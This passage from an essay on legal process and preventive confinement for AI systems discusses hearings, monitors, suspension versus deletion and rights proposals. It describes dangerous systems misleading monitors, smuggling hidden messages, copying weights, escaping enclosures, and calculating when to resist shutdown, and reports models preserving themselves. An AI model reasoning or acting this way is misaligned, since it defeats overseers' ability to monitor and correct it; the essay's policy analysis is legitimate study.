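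A special advocate's client can answer questions but does not know the evidence. In Alexander and Simon's procedure, the agent for a suspended system could see all the evidence, since the system would have no chance to misuse it. But the agent could not ask the system about any of it. Neither representative can get the client's answer to the most important allegation.

A hearing at which the client can give no instructions at all would probably be unfair under the standard in *A. and Others*. That judgment interprets the European Convention as it applies to human beings, and Alexander and Simon are working from American law, so it would not bind the courts they have in mind. Its reasoning still applies, because an advocate who lacks the client's knowledge can overlook a good defence whether the client is a human or an AI.

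### Getting instructions from the client

An AI system's records may contain some of what a human client would have to recall from memory. A log can show what instructions the system received, which files it opened and when. A human suspect seldom has such a complete record of his movements, so an AI system's agent may depend less on the client's account than a special advocate does. But the agent would need direct access to the logs, because a developer that wanted to justify a suspension could withhold those that helped the system.

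Logs may not show why the system did something or where to look for the explanation. Instructions given in advance would help only with allegations the system could foresee. A better solution might be to restart the system briefly on a disconnected machine, give it the allegation in writing, allow it one short written answer and suspend it again.

Suppose the system is accused of copying a password on 3 March. It answers that an engineer asked it to and says which message contained the request. The agent finds the message and gives it to the board. The board is persuaded by the message, which exists regardless of how eloquent the system is. Because the board never reads the system's answer, it runs little risk of being swayed by how the answer is worded.

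American law leaves some room for such a filter. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), a case about prices charged at livestock markets, the Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear", but allowed an examiner to take the evidence and subordinates to sift it, as long as the decision-maker considered it. An agent could act as the examiner. The filter works best, though, for facts that someone else can check. If the system's defence is that it regrets what it did, or never intended harm, the agent can find no message to prove it, and the board would have to either hear the system or decide without considering that defence.

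The agent could also carry dangerous messages out. Staff in separation centres suspected that prisoners used calls to their lawyers to reach family and associates. Hall could not tell whether this was true, but he thought junior legal staff might be open to pressure. In the United States, Special Administrative Measures restricted what the lawyer Lynne Stewart could pass on from her client Omar Abdel-Rahman, an Egyptian cleric convicted of plotting terrorism. In 2000 she told a reporter that he no longer supported a ceasefire by militants in Egypt. In 2005 a jury convicted her of crimes that included supporting terrorism.

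Stewart understood the message she was delivering, but an agent for a highly capable system might pass on a harmful instruction without recognising it, for example in computer code. Requiring agents to put the system's answers into their own words would remove many hidden messages, but it would sometimes also remove a detail that the defence needed. Repeated restarts also raise a moral problem, because a developer could restore the same saved state a hundred times and question it until it gave a damaging answer, with the system remembering none of the earlier attempts. If the system is a moral patient, the rules should limit the number of restarts and require the developer to disclose every answer.

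### Trusting the monitor

The monitor could be wrong, and in Alexander and Simon's procedure it acts before anyone has heard a defence. Suppose it watches 10,000 AI persons, of whom 10 are dangerous. If it flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 1% of the safe ones, it will suspend 9 dangerous systems and about 100 safe ones. More than nine in ten of the systems waiting for a hearing would be safe. Immediate suspension may still be reasonable if a dangerous system can do great harm within hours, but the board shouldn't treat a flag as strong proof. A safe system also has a lot to lose if the board works slowly.

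The more worrying failure is that the monitor misses a dangerous system that has learned to influence it. The monitor has to read what AI persons write, so they can write text meant to influence it, even if it has no goals of its own that they could exploit. Engineers could test the monitor with text designed to mislead it and have it examine the system's internal activity as well as its words. The tests would show how well the monitor resists tricks the engineers thought of, but a system more capable than the engineers may use others.

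Self-reporting faces a similar objection, because a deceptive system would not report itself. The promise could still be useful for honest systems that notice they have developed a fault. To encourage them to report it, the rules would have to keep the consequences of reporting light, for example by guaranteeing a quick review. If honest systems learned that a report usually led to years of suspension, they would have a reason to keep quiet too.

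The mixed board needs protection as well. AI members could follow technical evidence that human members might not understand, and they might notice when an argument is designed to manipulate people. But a member built from the same weights as the detainee could share its faults, and would be judging a near copy of itself. Excluding members from the detainee's model family would be an obvious rule, but it would not remove every conflict of interest. AI members from other families might favour lenient rules because they could be suspended themselves one day, and human members belong to the public that a mistaken release would endanger.

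### What a silenced detainee could have told

Restricting a detainee's speech also removes evidence of mistakes. If a developer suspends a safe system because of a faulty test, the system may be the only source of information about what went wrong. The developer may not want to find out, especially if the system's account could show that the company had ignored a warning or misreported a result. A developer could use the same restrictions to contain a dangerous system or to silence a witness, and outsiders might not be able to tell which it was doing.

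The four human regimes limit this danger by leaving the prisoner some route to a court. Breivik could sue the state while staff were stopping his letters. Provenzano's lawyers could argue that he was no longer dangerous when he could not make that case himself. Like Provenzano, a suspended system would depend entirely on its agent, so the agent should be able to request a new hearing whenever new evidence appears, without waiting for the next scheduled review.

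Even when a detainee can complain, the custodian may misread the complaint. Managers of the separation centres received 545 items of legal correspondence on behalf of prisoners between 2017 and 2025. Hall thought the volume showed "long-term entrenched hostility" to separation, and he may have been right in many cases. But a prisoner whom officials had separated by mistake would also keep objecting, so the number of letters is very weak evidence of whether the placements were justified. Only the content of the letters could help establish that. Hall's own criticism of the referrals suggests that some of the complaints deserved an answer.

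Refusing to speak can also count against a prisoner. Hall reports that many men in the centres would not discuss their offences or beliefs with psychologists, and he thinks this is why few of them left the centres. Three prisoners returned to ordinary prisons after engaging with staff. A persuasive AI system could face both suspicions, since its custodian might treat a good argument as manipulation and silence as concealment. A custodian who has forbidden the system to speak can't infer anything from its silence.

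One safeguard would be an independent inspector who could talk to the system, with limits on the length and speed of their conversations, and investigate what it said. She would have no power to release the system, so persuading her would be less useful to it than persuading a board member. She could examine the developer's records, interview its staff and publish what she found, leaving out anything dangerous. If she still came to believe in the system so strongly that she campaigned for its release, the board should ask her for the facts she had confirmed and disregard how sure she was.

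## Proportionality when the feared harm is very large

A custodian who has evidence of danger and has given the detainee a fair hearing must still show that confinement is proportionate. Under the legal test of proportionality, a restriction must serve a legitimate aim, be capable of achieving it (suitability), be no harsher than it needs to be (necessity), and not sacrifice more than it protects (balancing). Alexander and Simon expect courts to weigh an AI system's rights against human safety in this way. A detainee's capability affects suitability, necessity and balancing, and not always in the custodian's favour.

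The aim is seldom in dispute. Governments have a duty to protect people's lives, and Alexander and Simon argue that this duty would cover killings by AI. But they add that courts may defer less when a supposed right is really a disguised interest of the government. Developers can disguise their interests too. A company that keeps a powerful system on its premises mainly so that competitors can't use it isn't confining the system for public safety, even if the public happens to be safer.

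### Confinement that may not hold

A custodian who cannot hold a detainee cannot justify confinement by the protection it gives. But suitability is usually a matter of degree, because the breaches of 2026 do not show that every enclosure would fail. Suppose a system has a 20% chance of doing serious harm if it is free. An enclosure with a 90% chance of holding it lowers the risk to 2%. One with a 5% chance lowers the risk only to 19%, yet the system loses just as much freedom. A developer who announces that its system is too powerful for anyone to contain therefore weakens its own case for containing it.

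Confinement might increase the danger. Alexander and Simon suggest that systems may be less inclined to cooperate with people who treat them as objects. If confinement raised the chance that the system would try to do serious harm from 20% to 30%, the enclosure would need a one-in-three chance of holding to leave the public as safe as it would be without confinement. Nobody has measured such an effect in AI systems, but a custodian with a weak enclosure can't assume it is zero.

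Such a custodian has other options. It can decide not to build systems of this kind, though that doesn't help with one that already exists. It can suspend or delete the system, which can work even if no enclosure would hold it, because a system that isn't running cannot persuade a guard or find a flaw in its enclosure. The custodian would have to act in time and find every copy. It can also try to give the system a reason to cooperate.

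### Suspension and deletion

Deletion and suspension both stop a system from doing harm, so the next step, necessity, requires the custodian to choose the less harsh one. Alexander and Simon explain the difference using two rights that an AI person might have. The right to continuity of existence, a counterpart to the human right to life, would protect the system from permanent deletion and let it remain a single, lasting individual. The right to liberty would protect its freedom to be active in the world. States routinely restrict liberty through prisons and quarantine, but they need far stronger reasons to take a life.

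Suspending an AI system restricts its liberty but doesn't end its existence, as long as the custodian preserves its weights and state. Alexander and Simon point out that a computer works in separate clock cycles, so a digital system is always pausing, and suspension is a longer pause. They conclude that proportionality would permit suspension when it is enough to prevent extreme harm, but might not permit deletion, especially if the system has done nothing yet.

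The law professor Christopher Slobogin similarly argues in *Prevention as the Primary Goal of Sentencing* (2011) that a state could virtually never justify executing a prisoner to prevent a violent crime, even if it could prove he was almost certain to commit one, because prison would protect the public just as well.

A custodian might reply that suspension protects the public less well than deletion, because somebody could steal the stored weights or restart the system. That depends on how the weights are stored. An encrypted copy on a disconnected machine, with the key split among several institutions, would be hard to misuse, and a court could require this kind of storage before it allowed deletion. Cost is a weak excuse for deleting the system. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists, which Alexander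 and Simon cite as evidence that storage is affordable. But a company can go bankrupt, so a system with a right to continued existence would need a public body to take over the archive.

Bradley and Saad are less hopeful about stored copies. They ask when OpenMind, the company in their story, should back up the brain emulation Emma, and what would guarantee that nobody ever destroyed the backup. Each copy that OpenMind saves and restarts is another being it has created and owes something to. Suspension avoids some of this problem if the custodian stores only the system it has just stopped, but it leaves open what eventually happens to the copy.

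A permanent suspension amounts to deletion, as Alexander and Simon concede, so a custodian must keep showing that the suspension is necessary for as long as the system stays off. If there is only a 5% chance that anyone will ever restart the system, suspending it is nearly as bad as deleting it, and the custodian needs nearly as strong a reason.

Some measures may be milder than suspension. Alexander and Simon suggest letting a quarantined system keep living in a virtual world of its choice, if there is little risk of escape. Bradley and Saad would say that this still wrongs an innocent system, because jailing an innocent person is wrong however much freedom he has inside the prison. Their objection doesn't settle whether the virtual world is the milder measure, since necessity requires only a comparison between the available measures. That comparison is difficult because a system with unfinished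 projects might prefer a virtual world, while one that suffered from isolation might prefer to be off. A custodian could ask each system in advance, as a hospital asks patients which treatments they would refuse.

Retraining the system to remove a dangerous skill would let it keep running, but Bradley and Saad count the stunting of abilities among their ten wrongs. A capable system might reasonably prefer a year of suspension to losing part of its mind. A system capable enough to persuade someone to let it out of a virtual world also leaves the custodian with only the harsher measures.

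### Counting capability twice

If no milder measure would work, the custodian has to weigh the expected harm from release against the harm that confinement does to the detainee. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that an AI system could threaten humanity if its goals conflicted at least somewhat with ours, it could plan strategically, and it had at least moderate power to act in the world. This account suggests treating the expected harm as the product of four factors.

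| Part of the estimate | Does greater capability raise it? |
|---|---|
| Probability that the system's goals conflict with human safety | Not by itself |
| Probability that it acts on such goals | Often, because it is more likely to win |
| Probability that the attempt succeeds | Yes |
| Harm if the attempt succeeds | Yes |

Suppose a modest system has a 4% chance of having dangerous goals. If it has them, there is a 25% chance that it will act on them, and any attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding and killing 1,000 people. The expected number of deaths is 0.04 × 0.25 × 0.1 × 1,000, or 1. Suppose a much more capable system has the same 4% chance of having dangerous goals, but a 50% chance of acting on them, a 50% chance of success, and the means to kill 100,000 people. The expected number of deaths is then 1,000. The custodian can count capability three times without error because it separately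 affects the chance of acting, the chance of success, and the number of deaths.

It would be a mistake to raise the 4% to 40% on the assumption that such a powerful system must be dangerous. The expected number of deaths would rise from 1,000 to 10,000, with no evidence about the system's goals to support the increase. This mistake is easy to make without noticing. A developer may give a system a "high risk" rating partly because it did well in hacking tests, treat the rating as the probability of an attack, and then multiply it by the damage a skilled hacker could do.

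Capability could be evidence about goals if more capable systems turned out to have worse ones. The results so far are mixed. GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its task more often in simulations than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, but it falsified data far less often. Neither result would justify a general rule that more capable systems have more dangerous goals.

### When a tiny probability decides every case

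Even an honest estimate of the risk can leave a confined system with no protection if the possible harm is large enough. Suppose that keeping a safe system switched off permanently is as bad as killing one person, and that the feared catastrophe would kill all eight billion people on Earth. A custodian who compares expected harms should confine the system if the chance of catastrophe is greater than about one in eight billion. If wrongful confinement were as bad as killing a thousand people, the threshold would still be one in eight million.

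No system could show that its risk of an incident was below one in eight billion per test, because 95% confidence would require about 24 billion independent tests without an incident. The custodian would therefore confine every system, whatever the evidence, and the same calculation would justify deleting them, or almost any other treatment that reduced the risk slightly.

The sum would also justify terrible treatment of human beings. Some virologists know enough to help start a pandemic, and nobody could prove that the chance of a particular virologist doing so was below one in a billion. Bradley and Saad draw a comparison with assassinating innocent scientists for what their abilities might lead to. Almost everyone thinks such killings would be wrong, so either the sum leaves something out or almost everyone is badly mistaken. The comparison counts against relying on the size of the harm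 alone, but not against acting on a substantial probability of harm, which an untested Emma might present.

The arithmetic leaves out the remote chance that a safe system would prevent a catastrophe, for example by helping to stop a pandemic or a dangerous AI system. If a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe counts in favour of confinement, a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing one should count against it. Without evidence about which chance is larger, the custodian has no reason to give either more weight.

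The harm to AI systems can also be enormous. In Bradley and Saad's story, the final stage of testing lasts about ten billion subjective years, or 125 million human lives of 80 years. They argue that even a 1% chance that Emma has interests like a human's would mean vast expected harm. One per cent of 125 million is 1.25 million lifetimes. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone on Earth amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. A custodian who counted only the second figure would continue the testing, but one who counted both might have to stop. Bradley and Saad say that one can take their figure seriously without letting expected value settle every decision. If it did, the outcome would often depend on which speculative figures the custodian included.

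### Requiring more danger for harsher measures

Slobogin proposes a limit on the custodian that does not depend only on the final sum. He starts from *Jackson v. Indiana* (1972), in which a man found permanently unfit for trial challenged his prolonged detention. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the nature and length of such detention must bear "some reasonable relation" to its purpose. Slobogin takes this to mean that the state must prove greater danger, in both probability and size, to justify a harsher restriction.

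American police may briefly stop someone on the street if they have "reasonable suspicion", which judges in a survey put at a probability of roughly 20% to 30%. Slobogin suggests that imprisoning someone to prevent a crime should require a higher probability, perhaps 50%, and that the figure should rise if the imprisonment is long. He thinks execution would require near certainty, and the rule about using the least drastic means would exclude it anyway.

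These numbers were meant for crimes such as assault, and using them for an AI system that might kill millions would be reckless. Under a 50% rule, a custodian would have to release a system with a 40% chance of doing so. But a legislature could keep the structure and lower the figures, for example by requiring a 1% probability of catastrophe for a one-month suspension, 5% for a year and 20% for anything longer. A custodian who could argue only that catastrophe is not quite impossible would then be unable to suspend the system at all.

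Under such a minimum probability, a system with a real 0.5% chance of killing everyone would go free, although its expected harm would be 40 million deaths. Supporters of the rule must either accept this or set the minimum much lower. They could fairly add that custodians cannot measure a probability of 0.5% for a new system with any confidence, so in practice the rule would mostly exclude guesses.

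Slobogin (2021), in *Preventive Justice*, adds that the state should have to meet a higher standard as detention continues and regularly reassess the risk. The European Court of Human Rights similarly required more detailed reasons for Ramírez Sánchez's isolation as the years passed. This works well for prisoners because officials learn more about them over time, but a suspended system produces no new behaviour to study. If the required probability rose from 1% to 20% while the evidence stayed the same, the custodian would eventually have to restart nearly every system, including the dangerous ones. The rising standard would at least give the custodian a strong reason to study the weights or improve its tests before then.

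Slobogin would also require the state to offer treatment that could shorten the detention, but he doubts that courts would require it to develop new treatments. A right to available treatment would therefore do almost nothing for an AI system whose goals nobody knows how to correct. Such a system would benefit more from Alexander and Simon's proposal that the government spend money each year on finding a remedy.

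### Ability without conduct

Slobogin would let the state detain a person only for committing a crime or for conduct that posed an imminent risk of one, and these figures would matter only once that condition was met. His hardest example is a psychopath who belongs to a gang committed to defending its territory. Even if officials were highly certain that the man would soon be violent, Slobogin would not let them detain him until he acted.

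He argues that people cannot easily change their age, poverty or mental condition, so a state that detains them for these things leaves them no way to stay free. He adds that it gives officials great discretion over whom to detain. If detention depends on conduct that the law has defined beforehand, people can avoid it by behaving lawfully. An AI system has even less control over its abilities than a person has over poverty, since the developer chose the training that produced them. Confining the system for ability alone therefore penalises it for the developer's decision.

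The required conduct can fall short of a completed crime. Slobogin accepts, for example, the detention of someone who carries an infectious disease into a public place. An AI system might meet the same condition by copying its weights to an outside server, or by probing its enclosure for weaknesses after the developer told it not to. Slobogin would also require new conduct before officials made the detention harsher. Under that rule, a developer could not move a well-behaved system from a disconnected machine into suspension merely because new tests showed it was smarter than expected.

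The objection is that a very capable system's first harmful act could be the catastrophe. A state that waits for a violent man to act risks one victim or a few, which is terrible but leaves the state able to respond. Waiting is more reasonable for AI systems if smaller harmful acts usually come first, as the intrusions of 2026 did. But a system that planned carefully would avoid giving such warnings.

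A sensible compromise would make the conduct requirement depend on how harsh the measure is. Ability alone could justify precautions that restrict the system only slightly, such as keeping it away from networks that control hospitals. The custodian would need evidence of dangerous conduct or goals before a long suspension. In an emergency, it might suspend the system for a few days on ability alone while engineers repaired the weaknesses the system could exploit. This would still leave some risk from a patient, well-behaved system with dangerous goals, but probably no rule could remove that risk without also confining safe systems.

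### Paying for preventive confinement

Compensation could discourage custodians from acting on a tiny probability of harm. Slobogin mentions several commentators who think the state should pay people held for prevention rather than punishment. Richard Lippke calls this politically infeasible and doubts that money would much improve the conditions of detention. Slobogin prefers to compensate detainees with treatment, because the public might accept it and it could bring release closer.

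Money is of little use to a suspended system, but a developer could pay a fixed sum for each month of suspension into a trust that worked for the system's release. The developer would then bear some of the burden of excessive caution, which now falls entirely on the system. Payment would not make an unjustified suspension acceptable. Bradley and Saad note that paying slaves is better than not paying them but does not make slavery fair.

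### The custodian who made the danger

When the developer is also the custodian, it created the danger it cites to justify its actions, so Bradley and Saad's doubt about a creator's plea of self-defence applies. Criminal law is often similarly doubtful when a man starts a fight and then injures his opponent to save himself. His neighbours, who did not start the fight, keep their full right to defend themselves.

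The same division makes sense for AI. A public body acting for people at risk could count the full feared harm when deciding whether to suspend a system. The developer should not be able to use that harm to justify doing as it likes. Otherwise the balancing step would give a company more freedom over its system the more dangerous the company made it.

OpenMind might also argue that mistreating Emma is the lesser evil, because if it stopped to treat Emma well, a less scrupulous company would finish first, with worse results for everyone, including emulations. Bradley and Saad answer that this reasoning helps create the situation it describes. If every company mistreats its systems because it expects the others to, they all have to race. Companies that refused would reduce the pressure to race. Bradley and Saad admit that the ethics of such races is difficult, but think the leading company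 has a special duty not to make the race worse.

That is a fair point against the leader, though a company that slows down alone may lose to its competitors. A regulator could remove that excuse by holding every developer to the same conditions of confinement. It could also decide for itself whether to suspend a system, and make the developer pay for the suspension.

### Mistakes that nobody could correct

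The case for precaution is much stronger than it appears from the one-in-eight-billion example. Salib and Goldstein cite a 2023 survey in which thousands of AI researchers put the chance that humans lose control of advanced AI, leading to extinction or a similarly bad result, at about 19%. Many people who know the technology well therefore do not regard the danger as remote, though their opinion concerns the whole future of AI and does not give the probability that any particular system is dangerous.

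The case for precaution is also stronger when one of the two errors is permanent. A custodian who suspends a safe system by mistake can restart it with its weights and state intact, though the system will have missed whatever happened in the meantime. After a catastrophe that killed most people, there might be no one left to learn from the mistake. If better tests are likely within five years, a custodian could reasonably wait for them, even if waiting does some harm to safe systems.

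Judging systems one at a time can hide this danger. Suppose each release carries a 0.1% chance of an irreversible catastrophe, which a court might think low enough to let a particular system go. If courts released 1,000 such systems, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. A prison service that releases 1,000 people can expect some of them to commit crimes, but it can respond to each crime and adjust its policy. A regulator can't do that after an irreversible catastrophe, so it has to set a limit on the total risk before it considers individual cases.

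This argument justifies less than some custodians might want. It depends on the precaution being reversible, so it supports suspension far better than deletion, and it does not support confinement that makes a running system suffer. It also depends on the wait being useful. If the custodian does no research during the five years, it will face the same choice at the end, and the system will have lost that time without any benefit.

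### Making cooperation worthwhile

When confinement may fail and precaution comes too late, the custodian might still persuade the system that peace is in its interest. Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, argue that present law instead encourages conflict. An AI system is its developer's property, so a developer that finds the system's goals imperfect will want to switch it off or reprogram it. Either would stop the system from achieving its goals, so it has a reason to resist, and its resistance gives people more reason to defeat it quickly.

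They describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. The numbers in the table are invented and show how good each outcome is for each side.

| | The system stays peaceful | The system attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans stay peaceful | Humans 3, system 3 | Humans 0, system 5 |
| Humans attack | Humans 5, system 0 | Humans 1, system 1 |

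Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening to punish the system would not help much, because it already expects people to switch it off. They argue that a right not to be shut down would not help much on its own either, because humans could not credibly promise to respect it as AI systems became more powerful, and any gain for one side would be a loss for the other.

They propose instead to let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for injuries, as corporations already can. A contract in which each side promised not to destroy the other would be useless, because after a breach nobody would be left to sue. But the two sides could make billions of small bargains, such as people giving a system computing power for its own projects in exchange for a cure for a disease. Each bargain would leave both sides better off, and going to war would mean losing the gains from many future bargains.

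If future trade is worth 4 to each side, peace becomes worth 7 to each. A system that expects humans to stay peaceful then does better by staying peaceful too, because it gets 7 instead of the 5 it could get by attacking. But if it expects humans to attack, it still does better by attacking, because it gets 1 instead of 0. Trade therefore makes peace stable once both sides expect it, but isn't enough by itself to make them expect it.

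Greater capability makes such a peace harder to keep. If the system could seize everything humans own, a successful attack might be worth 9 instead of 5, and trade would have to be worth more than 6 to prevent it. Humans might also have little to sell to a system that does everything better. Salib and Goldstein reply by appealing to comparative advantage. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains by leaving the typing to him, because her time is worth more in surgery, and an AI system might likewise gain by leaving some work to humans. Salib and Goldstein think this could last longer than many people expect, but they do not claim that their proposal would remove the danger.

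The proposal could also weaken the case for preventive confinement. Slobogin thinks the state should detain people outside the criminal justice system only if serious punishment is unlikely to deter them. A system that expects to be deleted whatever it does is very hard to deter, but this is partly because of how the law treats it. If it owned property and could expect a future, it would have something to lose, and the state could rely more on ordinary penalties.

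### Whether rights would obstruct the off-switch

Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, thinks granting AI systems rights would be a serious mistake. In *AI showing signs of self-preservation*, a December 2025 Guardian article, he points to experiments in which AI models already act to preserve themselves. Giving them rights, he says, "would mean we're not allowed to shut them down". Alexander and Simon report that the historian Yuval Harari, the AI executive Mustafa Suleyman and the physicist Max Tegmark share this concern.

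The objection is strongest against an unconditional right to keep running, which neither Alexander and Simon nor Salib and Goldstein propose. A government can dissolve a corporation, and Alexander and Simon argue that it could do the same to an AI system whose only rights were those of a corporation. This answers Bengio's legal point but somewhat weakens Salib and Goldstein's argument, because a system that the government could dissolve at will would have less reason to count on decades of profitable trade.

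Alexander and Simon therefore want a guarantee that suspension will be temporary, with regular reviews and the system's state preserved. They argue that a system would then lose less by accepting the off-switch than by fighting it. Suppose that a system would lose 100 units of whatever it values if deleted and 10 if temporarily suspended, and that it has a 30% chance of resisting successfully. If switching off means deletion, it expects to lose 70 units by resisting and 100 by giving in, so it will resist. If it is 90% confident that someone will restart it, it expects to lose only 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 19 units by giving in, so it will accept.

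The guarantee fails if the system doesn't believe it. At 20% confidence, the system's expected loss from giving in is 82, so it will resist. Salib and Goldstein's doubts about human promises apply here, although a government could build trust by restarting the systems it suspends. The guarantee also fails if resistance is very likely to succeed. Even at 90% confidence, a self-interested system with more than an 81% chance of winning does better by resisting. Legal rights can therefore make it easier to shut down systems that would probably lose a fight, but they help much less with systems that would probably win.

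Bengio's worry applies more to the period after a suspension than to the moment of danger. Under Alexander and Simon's procedure, the monitor could stop a system before any hearing, so no lawsuit would delay the suspension. The delay and expense would come later, when the government had to keep defending the suspension against the system's agent, who might be using money the system had earned. A wealthy and capable system could choose excellent lawyers and lobby for weaker rules while it was still running. A legislature could limit AI systems' political spending and tax their trade to pay for the public's lawyers.
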